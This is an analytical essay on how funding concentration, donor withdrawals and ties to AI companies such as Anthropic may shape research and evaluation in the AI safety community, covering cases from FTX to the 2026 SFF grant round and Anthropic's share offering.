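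Nobody has measured whether misconduct is more common in these communities than in similar ones. Julia Wise of the Centre for Effective Altruism told TIME that she had received about 20 complaints a year, some about uncomfortable remarks and others about serious harassment. Dividing that by roughly 10,000 active members gives 2 complaints per 1,000 people a year, but this rate means very little because many victims don't report, several complaints may concern the same man, and some of the accused had only attended an event years earlier. A survey that asked the same questions in AI safety and at ordinary technology companies would be much more useful.

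### Nonlinear

Nonlinear is a small organisation that helps to start AI safety projects. In 2021 and 2022, its founders travelled and lived abroad with a few people who worked for them. Ben Pace, who works at Lightcone Infrastructure, investigated complaints from two of these workers, whom he called Alice and Chloe, and published *Sharing Information About Nonlinear* on LessWrong in September 2023. The dispute involved no sexual allegations.

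Pace reported that Chloe received about $1,000 a month plus living and travel expenses. Both women said the founders discouraged them from spending time with people outside the group. Pace thought their accounts were credible enough to justify warning others, and paid each woman $5,000 for coming forward.

Before publication, Nonlinear asked Pace to wait a week while it collected evidence, and one founder threatened to sue, but Pace went ahead. That December, Nonlinear published a long reply with screenshots and messages that it said disproved many of the claims. It disputed Alice's story that nobody would get her vegan food while she was ill, and argued that Chloe's pay, including housing, food and travel, was worth about $70,000 a year.

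Both descriptions of Chloe's pay could be accurate, but the form of payment greatly affects how easily a worker can leave. Someone who gets $70,000 in cash can save for a deposit on a flat, while someone who gets $12,000 in cash and the rest in shared accommodation loses most of the package on the day she resigns. If she had saved half her cash for six months, she would have $3,000.

The inquiry had problems of its own. Pace's employer runs the website where he published, and Pace decided how much time the accused had to answer. A later critique on the same forum argued that he should have waited for Nonlinear's evidence, as newspapers are normally expected to. But Alice and Chloe had no HR department to complain to, and a lawsuit would have been slow and expensive. In this community, a public post by a well-known member was one of the few ways to get a complaint heard.

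### Deference and dissent

The best-known complaint about suppressed research criticism came from England. In December 2021, Carla Zoe Cremer, then at Oxford, and Luke Kemp, at Cambridge, published *Democratising Risk*. They argued that the study of human extinction relied too heavily on a "techno-utopian" outlook that few people share and should include a much wider range of values and methods.

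In an accompanying EA Forum post, Cremer and Kemp said they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors because of the paper. Some colleagues had assured them that the community welcomed criticism, while others tried to prevent publication, largely because they feared offending funders. The post describes what colleagues thought funders might do, but no threat from a funder. It is a clearer case of such anticipation than most because two people reported it openly.

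Reviewers may also have advised against publication because they thought the argument was weak, and someone who receives such advice can easily mistake the motive. British academics who depend on the same few donors can fear losing money just as strongly as people who share houses in Berkeley, so funding concentration explains this case better than close friendships do.

The causes of deference are harder to identify. Larissa Hesketh-Rowe, a former chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism who later worked at Leverage, told Bloomberg that people had deferred to high-status members who called AI risk vital. She said that agreeing put people in the popular group, and that those who didn't understand the argument worried about seeming stupid. About ten effective altruists made a broader case against deference in *Doing EA Better*, which they published anonymously on the EA Forum in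 January 2023.

Close ties can make deference misleading even when everyone is honest, because a newcomer may not be able to tell whether friends reached the same view separately or adopted it from one person. Suppose a newcomer thinks a plan is as likely to be good as bad, and an informed friend is twice as likely to endorse a good plan as a bad one. If four friends at a dinner party endorse the plan and each has examined it, the newcomer should be 94% confident that it is good. If three of them are trusting the fourth, the newcomer should be 67% confident.

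But deference is often sensible in a field with few experts. A newcomer who had to bet on which of two research directions was better should usually choose the one a senior researcher favours. Deference works less well once the newcomer starts work, because no senior researcher can pass on every consideration behind a judgement, and someone who knows only the conclusion won't know how to adapt it. Deference can also spread through famous blogs, without personal contact. At MIRI, someone told Taylor that she could doubt AI would arrive soon only if she thought she reasoned better than Yudkowsky. Taylor added that Yudkowsky himself would have rejected that argument.

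Plenty of evidence contradicts the idea that the community silences its critics. Members published the main complaints about Leverage, MIRI and Nonlinear on LessWrong, which the community runs. *Democratising Risk* got a large and mostly respectful audience on the EA Forum. In November 2022, days after FTX collapsed, a post accusing effective altruism of neglecting good governance scored 453 points on the forum. None of these accounts describes a funder withdrawing a grant from someone who had criticised it, and SFF's decision about John Wentworth is the closest documented case.

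However, much of this criticism came after the damage was public, and attacking FTX's governance took less courage once the company was bankrupt. Readers were much less welcoming to Keerthana Gopalakrishnan, an AI researcher who wrote in the same month that the movement's sexual culture was hostile to women. One commenter called her post bigoted towards polyamorous people, another said it would "pollute the epistemic environment", and she later took it down.

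Part of the difference may be that Gopalakrishnan's criticism concerned readers' own relationships and friends, while few readers had personal ties to FTX's managers. Her post also criticised a way of life that many readers had chosen and valued, which would provoke an argument in most communities.

Outsiders can also find that the community accepts doubt only within limits. *Public hands* (Thornton, 2026) gives a satirical account of a Lighthaven event for people afraid that AI would kill them. When the moderator asked sceptics to raise their hands, Thornton and a friend did so and ended up following a panellist to a separate room. The organisers may have wanted to give them a proper discussion, but the rest of the audience wouldn't have heard it.

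Dissent from an employer can also be orthodox within the community. In September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to Duncan, Coxon left two months before his shares vested. Within hours, Anthropic's head of alignment science publicly agreed with Coxon's warning.

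Coxon gave up a lot of money to speak freely about his industry, but his warning matched what many AI safety researchers already thought. A researcher who came to believe that the danger was small or distant would be a better test of independence from the community. Taylor, who expected human-level AI later than MIRI's leaders did, is the closest example among these witnesses, and she published her forecasting work only after she left.

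## When funding stopped or changed: FTX, Good Ventures and the 2026 grant rounds

Sudden changes in funding give slightly better evidence of a funder's influence than accounts from the people it funded. Those people can describe what it was like to depend on the funder, but they can't say what they would have written with someone else's money. If a donor stops giving for reasons unrelated to the research and a researcher's conclusions then shift, the donor may well have influenced the earlier ones.

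Donors rarely withdraw while everything else stays the same. In these cases, other things changed in the same months, and in 2024 and 2026 funders withdrew partly because of who the grantees were or what they had said.

### The FTX collapse

Between February and August 2022, the FTX Future Fund gave or promised about $32 million to AI safety projects. Open Philanthropy gave the field about $73 million that year, SFF about $7 million and the LTFF about $5 million. The Future Fund, which hadn't existed in January, supplied roughly 27% of the four funders' total. Its grants included $5 million for Ought, which was building an AI research assistant, and $1.5 million for work on alignment theory at Cornell.

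FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. The fund's staff resigned that week and warned that it would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised.

Grantees who already had their money risked having to return it. US bankruptcy law lets an estate try to recover certain payments made in the 90 days before the filing, and gifts made up to two years before it if the donor was insolvent or committing fraud at the time. Grants paid after mid-August 2022 were the most exposed, but every grant paid that year carried some risk.

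Suppose a small group received $300,000 in September and had spent $100,000 of it on salaries by November. If the estate demanded the full amount, the group would owe $300,000 but have only $200,000 of the grant left. The cautious response was to stop spending, so the collapse tied up money that grantees already had as well as money they were expecting.

Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, repaid about $26.8 million, the full amount it had received from FTX in 2022. Lightcone Infrastructure, which had also taken FTX money, settled separately with the FTX estate. An organisation could do the work it had promised and still have to raise some of the money for it again.

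Other donors replaced much of the lost funding. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* lists about $18 million for 2022 and $42 million for 2023, of which $9.6 million went through Lightspeed Grants, another programme that Tallinn funded. The $24 million increase is three-quarters of what the Future Fund had given or promised to AI safety, though SFF's totals include other causes. It is hard to know whether Tallinn gave more because FTX had failed, since ChatGPT came out less than three weeks after the bankruptcy and gave anyone worried about AI another reason to act quickly.

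Open Philanthropy became more cautious after FTX's bankruptcy and paused most new commitments to reducing long-term risks for a while. Meta's share price also fell by nearly two-thirds in 2022, which shrank Moskovitz's fortune. Funding became more concentrated too, since without FTX, Open Philanthropy's share of the four funders' 2022 total would have been 86% instead of 62%.

### What changed after FTX

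Four years later, in *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, Young (2026) was still asking the community to list its errors, and suspected that a similar period of freewheeling grants had begun. Young, an evaluator for Lightcone Commons, thought Open Philanthropy should have set money aside to investigate Bankman-Fried, along with Moskovitz and Tuna, however awkward that would have been. Young also wanted someone to investigate current funders, and invited journalists to apply for grants to do it.

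The Future Fund had given budgets to regrantors and kept their names private, partly so that their role wouldn't distort the community. Young had heard that friend groups tried to impress regrantors anyway, and that one regrantor had funded people they found attractive. These stories are second-hand, but they point to a real weakness in keeping the names private. In a dense network, a regrantor's friends are likely to find out about the role, while strangers can't apply because they don't know about it.

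Manifund chose to name its regrantors publicly. Regranting has since grown. Manifund reports that SFF's Speculators now share about $20 million, up from $4 million when their programme began.

Under the terms in Habryka's (2026) *Lightcone Commons*, funders must pay within two months of finalising their grants. The platform permanently bars those who don't and looks for replacements. This rule might have helped some FTX grantees by reducing the time they spent relying on a promise, but it can't protect grantees from an estate that tries to recover the money after payment.

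### Good Ventures narrows its giving

In 2024 Good Ventures stopped funding several kinds of work that Open Philanthropy had supported, including the Rationalist community's institutions (such as Lightcone and MIRI), some right-of-centre policy groups, outreach to school pupils, and research on whether AI systems could be sentient. Moskovitz's reasons included the risk to his reputation and the limited time he and Tuna had to oversee and defend a wide range of grants.

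Unlike FTX, Good Ventures still had its money and kept funding most of the field, so the organisations it dropped had to compete for funding from the other donors.

Benjamin Todd, a recommender in SFF's 2024 round, guessed that many of the groups Good Ventures wouldn't fund could reach only about a quarter of the field's philanthropic money. He estimated that in that round their funding bar, the least good per dollar a project must promise to win a grant, was 1.5 to 3 times higher than other applicants'. If an ordinary project needed a score of 10, an excluded one would need between 15 and 30, so an excluded project that scored 14 would miss out on a grant because fewer donors were available to it.

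Todd's figure is one experienced person's judgement of how scarce the money was. It doesn't measure what the excluded groups would have done with more. It influenced at least one donor, who reported selling $200,000 more in OpenAI shares than planned in order to give sooner. SFF recommended over $19 million in that round, against an original target of $5 million to $15 million, but Todd thought large gaps remained.

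A member of Open Philanthropy's AI governance team defended the organisation, and thought that most guesses about why it had declined a project were wrong. The team member said that in the past year it had helped move tens of millions of dollars from other donors to work on catastrophic risks, including to organisations that Good Ventures had recently stopped funding. The team member also said it had supported hundreds of people who disagreed with it about fundamental questions, including some who doubted that AI posed a catastrophic risk at all.

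The staff member acknowledged that Good Ventures would not fund some right-of-centre advocacy, but said that the boundaries were fuzzy and that good proposals were scarcer than money. Oliver Habryka, whose organisation had lost its support, replied that Open Philanthropy didn't know most of the people who could do such work, partly because of its own earlier choices. Either explanation could produce the same short list of applicants. People who expect a refusal don't apply, so the funder sees few good applications.

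They also disagreed about how much other donors mattered. Habryka estimated that Good Ventures provided about 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced, and offered to bet that the share was above 90%. The staff member denied that it was 95%. Other donors gave over $100 million on Open Philanthropy's advice in 2024. Habryka put Good Ventures' giving at about $600 million a year, which would make its share at most about 86%. But he wanted to exclude money that donors would have given to the same projects anyway. The 95% figure would then hold only if at least two-thirds of the $100 million would have gone to those projects without any advice, which seems high but not absurd.

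Habryka also expected Open Philanthropy's estimates to be least accurate where Good Ventures had strong feelings about reputation, because an adviser that repeatedly disagrees with its main donor will find the relationship difficult. Open Philanthropy would then be anticipating the donor's reaction in its own estimates, before any grantee was involved. This is plausible, but Habryka gave no example of an estimate that had changed for this reason.

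He also guessed that publicly criticising Moskovitz could cost someone a grant from Good Ventures. Lightcone's later history offers a partial test.

### Lightcone and its former donor

Lightcone had to settle with the FTX estate and then lost its funding from Good Ventures, and by the end of 2024 it was badly short of money. It appealed to the public in annual donation drives. Habryka kept criticising Open Philanthropy in detail while Lightcone was looking for donors, which is some evidence that losing money hadn't made him more cautious.

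Moskovitz was on the tentative list of funders when Habryka launched Lightcone Commons in July 2026. He planned to give about $5 million in the first round and $10 million over the first year if that round went well. Tallinn had offered $10 million on condition that others gave $10 million too. The other pledges on the list came to at least $9.3 million, so Moskovitz's money may well have been needed to meet the condition.

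The round then grew to an expected $45 million. Lightcone Commons charges funders 3% for the platform, which would earn Lightcone $1.35 million before any discounts for large donors. Evaluators get another 2%.

Moskovitz is paying for a service here, which is different from resuming grants to Lightcone. He decides which evaluators and projects get his money, and no funder on the platform can block another's grant. A donor who worries about his reputation can use the same software as donors who fund things he would rather avoid. The platform's website includes the complaint that funders often "aggressively police the associations and reputations of their grantees". The website doesn't name Good Ventures, but the complaint fits what happened in 2024.

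Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) gives another argument for a shared platform. Many new donors will be busy people from AI companies, and Mowshowitz expects them to pick safe and obvious charities, hand their money to cautious institutions that all make the same mistakes, or be won over by people who are good at asking for it. Mowshowitz is one of the platform's evaluators and earns a fee from money that follows his advice. He also worries that having so much money to direct could distort what people tell him, although he hasn't noticed this in four rounds at SFF.

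Moskovitz's money could also reach the same group twice. A commenter on Habryka's announcement asked whether a Coefficient grant could count as matching money for a grant that Moskovitz made through Lightcone Commons. If so, a group might report raising matching funds even though both grants came from Moskovitz.

### Redwood's $22,060

Redwood Research's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, according to tax filing figures cited in the newsletter article *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. The article describes the drop as a sign that independent safety research is fragile, but notes that a grant cycle may simply have ended.

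Annual revenue is a poor guide to how such an organisation is doing. US charities generally record an unconditional grant in the year the donor promises it, even if the money arrives over several years. A laboratory that wins $9 million for three years and spends it evenly would report this:

| Year | Reported revenue | Cash received | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $9m | $3m | $3m |
| 2 | $0 | $3m | $3m |
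| 3 | $0 | $3m | $3m |

Its revenue disappears in the second year even though its work hasn't changed. If the donor pays everything at the start, the cash column is as uneven as the revenue column.

Redwood's other figures are less alarming. It spent $2.9 million in 2024 and had $6.5 million in assets left, enough to last more than two years at that rate. It was still spending the large sums that Open Philanthropy and other donors had given it in earlier years.

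But Redwood's assets had fallen from $12 million in two years. If those years were 2023 and 2024, and its debts barely changed, it must have spent about $12.6 million in 2023. Its spending then dropped by more than three-quarters, which matters more than the revenue figure. Part of the drop may be because Redwood had been running the Constellation office, which later became a separate organisation.

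In 2026, Coefficient gave Redwood a grant that it lists as more than $70 million over two years. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) puts the grant at $36 million, which could be roughly one year's share. Spread evenly, the grant would let Redwood spend about twelve times as much each year as it did in 2024. If Redwood records all of it in 2026, its filings will show a sharp rise in revenue that year, followed by another apparent collapse.

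Redwood will be more vulnerable at its new size than it was in 2024. If a group that spends $3 million a year loses its main donor, it can ask several others for money, but one that spends $35 million would need more than half the total SFF recommended in its 2026 main round.

### The 2026 SFF round

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) planned its 2026 grants with Tallinn as the only funder and expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million across all its rounds. Then Moskovitz joined, and the main round alone reached $63.1 million. The second donor explains only some of the increase, because Tallinn's share, $34.1 million, itself exceeded SFF's upper estimate of $28 million for the round.

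The money was also split differently than the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) had expected. Its *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* gave the general track, which had six recommenders, a larger budget than either of the two specialised tracks. But the Freedom track, for which SFF had estimated $2 million to $4 million, received $31.2 million, while the general track received $13.5 million. Funders decide late in the process how much money each recommender controls, so nobody applying in the spring could have known which track would receive the most.

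Some applicants got a recommendation but no grant. Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC) runs the process and handles the grants. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) says SFC takes responsibility for the effects of grants it helps make and can decline to handle one, most likely when it thinks the risks outweigh the benefits. Manifund adds SFC doesn't want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" public debate about AI.

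SFC's chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, conceded in September that the process had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators. SFC hadn't facilitated some of the applications that evaluators had recommended. *SFF is very suboptimal* had complained earlier about confusing eligibility rules, some of which aimed to stop "advocacy" projects from taking a large share of the money. Another recommender replied that SFF had suggested not writing about their main concern until it had a final policy in September, and agreed to wait. Asking someone to delay criticism is much milder than asking them to drop it, but the delay kept the complaint out of public view while SFF was settling the policy.

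SFC has a fairly strong case for using its discretion over violence. A company that passes money to someone who encourages attacks would share the blame, and refusing to fund that person has nothing to do with research findings. The rule about inflaming debate is harder to apply. A group that wants to campaign bluntly against AI companies can't easily tell what the rule forbids, so it may tone down its message before it applies for a grant.

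SFC's discretion also means that one enthusiastic recommender may no longer be enough to get an unpopular project funded, because SFC must tolerate the project too.

SFC formed an advisory panel of nine organisations to get outside opinions on disputed grants. Manifund names four of them: the Center for AI Safety, CHAI, FAR.AI and the Foundation for American Innovation. SFC asked the panel to look at 30 to 35 proposals and give a positive opinion, a negative opinion or none. SFC says the panel can only advise, and that its earlier messages wrongly said the panel could approve or veto grants.

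SFC wants advice from organisations active in the same area as the proposed grant. These organisations know the subject, but they may compete with the applicant for money or staff, and some have taken SFF's money themselves. Applicants could better judge these possible conflicts of interest if they knew who the other five organisations were.

SFF announced a recommendation for John Wentworth on 30 September 2026 and withdrew it on 3 October, over public statements that it said had come to its attention after the announcement. He had already received a smaller, faster grant, and the funders declined to pay the rest. SFF later cut the round's published total by about $1.4 million, but it warned that details of several recommendations might change, so the size of his lost grant can't be inferred from that figure.

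SFF's notice didn't identify the statements, so other grantees can't tell what to avoid, and a cautious person may avoid more than SFF intended. SFF may have had decent reasons not to repeat the statements.

SFF acted in public. A funder that quietly declined to renew a grant would have left no record, and the applicant might never have learned why. Counting documented cases therefore makes open funders look worse than secretive ones.

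Wentworth could look for money on Lightcone Commons, where no funder can block another's grant. But Tallinn and Moskovitz, the two funders who declined to pay the rest of his SFF grant, are also the largest named funders there.

### The end of the Long-Term Future Fund

The LTFF had almost stopped making grants by the time EA Funds closed it in August 2026. Until 2024 it made 100 to 200 grants a year, worth $5 million to $6 million. Manifund found only 20 in the public database for 2025, worth $1.2 million, and 13 for 2026.

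According to its outgoing managers, the fund closed partly because of friction with its host organization over grants to individuals, for-profit companies and work close to policy, though these were plausible uses of its money. In earlier years its median grant was around $23,000, and a grant that small can need as much checking as a $200,000 one.

Newcomers who needed a few months' salary were the most exposed. For them the worst year was probably 2025, before anyone announced the LTFF's closure. Manifund supported 144 projects that year, but BlueDot had made only 27 grants, worth about $12,000 in total, before 2026. By the time the LTFF formally closed, BlueDot was making far more small grants than the LTFF ever had, so an applicant in late 2026 was probably better off than one in 2025.

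The fund had about $3.7 million left. Around $2.8 million of that was for existing applicants, mostly through the first Lightcone Commons round, and $0.9 million was a seed grant to the Transformative AI Fund. The new fund had published no grants by 1 November.

Most of the LTFF's judges are still involved in grantmaking. Several former managers planned to continue through Lightcone Commons and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, a smaller offshoot of the LTFF. Caleb Parikh, who headed the LTFF, runs that offshoot, evaluates projects for Lightcone Commons and advises the Transformative AI Fund. An applicant who is rejected by the LTFF and then applies to all three may encounter Parikh at each one.

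### Budgets changed, but did conclusions?

No published account of these episodes identifies a researcher who changed a conclusion because they gained or lost funding. FTX was a weak test because its fund lasted only nine months and had little time to influence anyone. Redwood kept working on AI control through a year of low funding, but it had little reason to change direction because it had reserves and its main funder later returned.

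Lightcone is the clearest case of an organisation that lost a large donor and kept criticising that donor's adviser. But it mostly runs a website and a venue, and Habryka is unusually willing to argue in public, so a junior researcher with three months' savings might behave very differently.

A proper test would compare the groups that Good Ventures dropped in 2024 with similar groups that it kept. Suppose 20% of the articles from each set criticised AI companies before the change, and two years later the figure was 35% for the dropped groups and 30% for the others. Ten points of the dropped groups' fifteen-point rise would probably reflect events that affected everyone, and at most five would be due to losing the donor. The result would still be uncertain, because Good Ventures may have dropped the groups that were already becoming more outspoken.

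These episodes suggest that a donor who leaves by choice can be harder to replace than one who goes bankrupt. After FTX failed, other funders could assume that many of its former grantees were good projects with bad luck. When Good Ventures left an area over concerns about its reputation, other donors had to consider whether funding that area would hurt their reputations too, and the most cautious would stay away.

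The next shock could hit many donors at once. Stan reported in September 2026 that the next wave of money, perhaps $40 billion a year, depended on two stock market listings. Much of it would come from people whose wealth is in Anthropic or OpenAI shares, and bad news about AI could push down the value of both companies' shares together. FTX and Meta were very different businesses, yet both lost most of their value in 2022. If an organisation's ten donors all hold shares in the same two companies, a fall in those shares could reduce what all ten can give, even though the organisation's funding looks well diversified.

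## Disclosures and ownership records: ties between funders, evaluators and AI companies

Donors whose wealth is in AI shares gain when AI companies do well, yet some of the charities they support exist to judge whether those companies are safe. Grant pages, Anthropic's stock market filing and donors' own statements document many of these ties. Such records can show that someone had a conflict of interest, but the person's later actions are the best evidence of whether it affected their judgement.

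### The OpenAI grant

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million over three years for OpenAI, then a non-profit. That was about nine times as much per year as CHAI's first grant. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), the partnership that came with the grant mattered more to the case for it than the money did. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other member. He planned to visit about once a week and to encourage alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend.

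Open Philanthropy disclosed near the end of the page that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. It also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

These ties may have affected the reasoning for the grant. Open Philanthropy wanted a close relationship with a leading AI research organisation, and it picked out OpenAI and DeepMind "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors". It didn't name the advisers it asked, but at least two of its advisers worked at OpenAI. It also saw the existing informal relationships as an advantage because they would make communication easier.

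A funder with no friends at OpenAI might have made the same choice. Open Philanthropy thought that if very powerful AI arrived early, OpenAI would probably be extraordinarily important, and that forecast has held up well. Whether the grant made OpenAI safer is much less clear. OpenAI created a profit-making arm in 2019, and Karnofsky left the board in 2021. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, joined the board that year and was one of the four directors who dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he returned within days. At least one director from the funder's network was therefore willing to act against the company's management, but she didn't have enough power to succeed.

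In a footnote on the grant page, Open Philanthropy also warned that an organisation with one main funder may become accountable mostly to that funder. The funder must then either give advice that nobody else balances or leave the organisation with almost no accountability. OpenAI had plenty of other income, but Open Philanthropy acknowledged that this was less true of its other AI grantees.

Readers know about the shared house because the grant was made in March 2017. That August, Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing such ties and removed most of the old disclosures from its website. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* explains that decision-makers still consider relationships before they approve a grant, but that some public disclosures had seemed to invade the privacy of staff and grantees needlessly. That concern is fair when the tie is a romance, but the change also left the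 public record least complete for the years in which the field grew most. The lack of disclosed conflicts after 2017 is therefore very weak evidence that there were none.

### Who owned Anthropic

The Amodeis and five colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough. People who already funded AI safety research provided much of the early capital. Tallinn led the first investment round, which raised $124 million, and Moskovitz took part. FTX invested $500 million in 2022.

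FTX's bankruptcy estate sold its Anthropic shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, which went towards repaying creditors. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Matrice Jacobine, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their stake to a non-profit in early 2025 so that they wouldn't personally profit from selling it. Their spokesman declined to name the non-profit.

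The transfer removes the conflict of interest created by personal profit, but another remains. If the non-profit sells the shares to pay for grants, a higher share price will mean more grants, and someone who plans to give away nearly all their money may care about that as much as about personal profit. Until the couple name the non-profit, outsiders cannot check whether it funds organisations that evaluate Anthropic.

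Moskovitz's public statements, however, conflict with this interest. On the day Anthropic listed its shares, Moskovitz, who used to attend its board meetings as a non-voting observer, said he had invested "to promote safety, not racing" and that the company and its competitors should slow down. A grantee who wants to please him therefore has little reason to praise Anthropic. Tallinn is in a similar position, because the speed limits he asks for would probably reduce the value of any Anthropic shares he still holds.

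Karnofsky joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025. By then he had married Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and no longer ran Open Philanthropy. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports no evidence that his new job influenced any grant, but objects that no mechanism existed to prevent such influence. That objection is slightly too strong, since Open Philanthropy's staff were supposed to weigh their relationships before each decision. But a rule about ties to the applicant can easily fail to cover ties to the company the applicant evaluates. For example, a grant officer who admires Karnofsky may have no connection with a group that applies for money to test Anthropic's models.

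People also move from funders to evaluators. METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, lists Ajeya Cotra on its staff page as a risk assessor. She led Coefficient's technical AI safety programme in 2024. A former grantmaker brings METR wide knowledge of the field, but also friendships with the people who decide on its rivals' grants.

### Company money, staff money and founders' money

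Anthropic sold its shares to the public in November 2026 at $83 each. Different people control different parts of the giving that could follow, though commentators often add it all up. The table uses the estimates that Canelakes (2026) collected in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, converted to the offering price where necessary.

| Source | Who controls it | Value at $83 a share | When it could arrive |
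|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | The company | $70bn | No timetable |
| Staff pledges | Individual employees | $20bn | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Company match for staff pledges | The company pays after staff pledge | $46bn | Depends on the pledges |
| Founders' pledge | The seven founders | $112bn | Mostly from late 2027 |

The total is about $249 billion, or nearly 18% of the company, which is consistent with the "roughly 20%" Anthropic gave in the Associated Press's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). Every $10 change in the share price changes the total by about $30 billion.

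The founders' part is the largest and the least certain. They have pledged 80% of their shares, but the stock market filing calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Sataua (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that the founders jointly control 50.1% of the vote on most matters, and that each can give away 98% of their shares and still have a say in how that vote is cast. An evaluator with a grant from one of them is therefore funded by someone who helps run the company, even if the cheque comes from a private foundation.

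Anthropic owns the Public Benefit Fund outright, and the company's board may add another 2% of its shares each time the value rises by half. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) suggests that the fund might make large donations to charities or pay particular groups of people directly, and rules out using its shares for lobbying or political giving. AI safety non-profits may receive little of the money, because Anthropic intends to keep doing safety research inside the company.

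If the fund did support an evaluator, the simplest form of direct pressure would be for a manager to end the grant after an unfavorable report. Outside shareholders could add to that pressure by asking why they are paying the company's critics. They may well ask, because Weinberg reports in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the company's charitable commitments already appear as a large non-cash cost in the figures it gave investors.

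Staff money is different because no single person directs it. About half of Anthropic's employees, more than 2,500 people, take part in the donation programme. They don't need a manager's approval for their opinions, and some will disagree with the company. Many can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). The money could take even longer to reach charities because many employees give through donor-advised funds, which have no annual payout requirement.

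The matching rules give some employees much more influence than others. Anthropic adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving staff, but only one for newer staff. An early employee's $1 million pledge therefore becomes $4 million, while a recent employee's becomes $2 million. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reports that most early employees came from the AI safety community and many from effective altruism. The staff most likely to fund AI safety have the largest match and are also the most likely to have friends among the applicants.

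A lot of the money will go elsewhere. Charities that work on poverty and animal welfare are preparing for it too. Coefficient is likely to advise many of the new donors, though Berger, its chief executive, has said he doesn't expect it "to play an overwhelmingly dominant role".

### The case for expecting capture

An essay published on the EA Forum in March 2026, which *Who Funds the Watchdogs* summarises, argues that this wealth will weaken the organisations that are supposed to oversee Anthropic. Effective altruism persuaded people that AI safety was important, and some of them joined AI companies, which made them rich. They will now give through advisers who share their background, and some of the recipients will evaluate the companies the money came from.

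Donors can influence evaluation work without threatening any evaluator. Those who believe in Anthropic will tend to prefer work that is compatible with its survival, such as tests that feed into its voluntary safety policy, over groups that want a government to stop it. Holman and Bruner modelled this kind of selection with drug companies. It could begin before anyone donates because, as one reader of the essay pointed out, Anthropic mostly hires people who already think that building advanced AI can be responsible.

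The essay counts an organisation as captured once its funding weakens its capacity to publish a finding that threatens the funder, whether or not it currently has such a finding. This is its response to the obvious objection that a community is merely funding what it believes in. The definition is too broad to be of much use, because an evaluator that publishes one harsh report after another counts as just as captured as a silent one with the same donors. "Dependent" would be a better word, and it would leave open whether dependence changes an evaluator's reports.

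The essay does better when it turns to predictions. If the worry is right, three things should happen within five years:

- Money derived from Anthropic shares will make up a dominant share of funding for AI safety non-profits, which the essay puts at more than 40%.
- Organisations that have called for binding limits on advanced AI will grow more slowly than the field's funding as a whole.
- METR's budget will grow more slowly than those of evaluators closer to Anthropic, unless METR finds substantial money from governments or other sources outside the industry.

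The author would accept that they were wrong if more than half of the money came from outside the industry and evaluators' findings led to binding constraints on Anthropic.

The first prediction could easily come true. The field's philanthropic funding for 2026 is about $1.85 billion by Manifund's estimates. If that stayed the same and Anthropic money were added to it, the Anthropic money would pass 40% of the combined total at a little over $1.2 billion a year. Donors would just reach that amount, giving $1.245 billion, if they gave away 5% of the $249 billion each year and a tenth of that went to AI safety.

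If more than 40% of the money came from Anthropic shares, that would show that the field had become dependent on Anthropic's wealth, but not that anyone had softened a report. The threshold also overlaps with the author's test for being wrong. If 45% of the money came from Anthropic shares and 55% from outside the industry, the first prediction would be correct, but half of that test would also be met. People would also have to agree on what counts as Anthropic money. If the non-profit that holds Moskovitz's former stake sells it to fund safety research, the grants would come from Anthropic shares, but the donor behind them wants Anthropic to slow down.

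The second prediction is closer to the real worry, but groups that campaign for binding limits could also grow slowly because they lose political fights or because donors of every kind find them unpersuasive. It would be fairer to compare donors rather than recipients, by checking whether people with Anthropic shares support such groups less than people without shares who care equally about AI risk. Anthropic itself has given $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. That counts against a crude version of the theory, in which the company pays only for silence, but a company can support rules it likes and still oppose stricter ones.

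Critics of the essay could also point out that Anthropic's employees disagree with one another. The author replies that capture doesn't require donors to be unanimous, only that enough of them agree to tilt the field. Both claims can be true. If a tenth of that $1.245 billion went to groups that want Anthropic to stop or submit to outside control, they would receive about $125 million a year, roughly twice what SFF recommended in its 2026 main round. These groups would have much more money than they do now, but groups that tolerate Anthropic would get nine times that amount, and would find it easier to hire the best people and be seen by officials as representing the field.

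Growth in other funding is a stronger objection. Governments in Britain, the European Union and elsewhere are paying for their own evaluators, and some older foundations have started to give to AI safety. The essay concedes that if this money grows fast enough, the worst version of the problem may never occur. But to keep Anthropic money at 40% of funding once it reaches $5 billion a year, everyone else would have to provide $7.5 billion a year, about four times the 2026 total.

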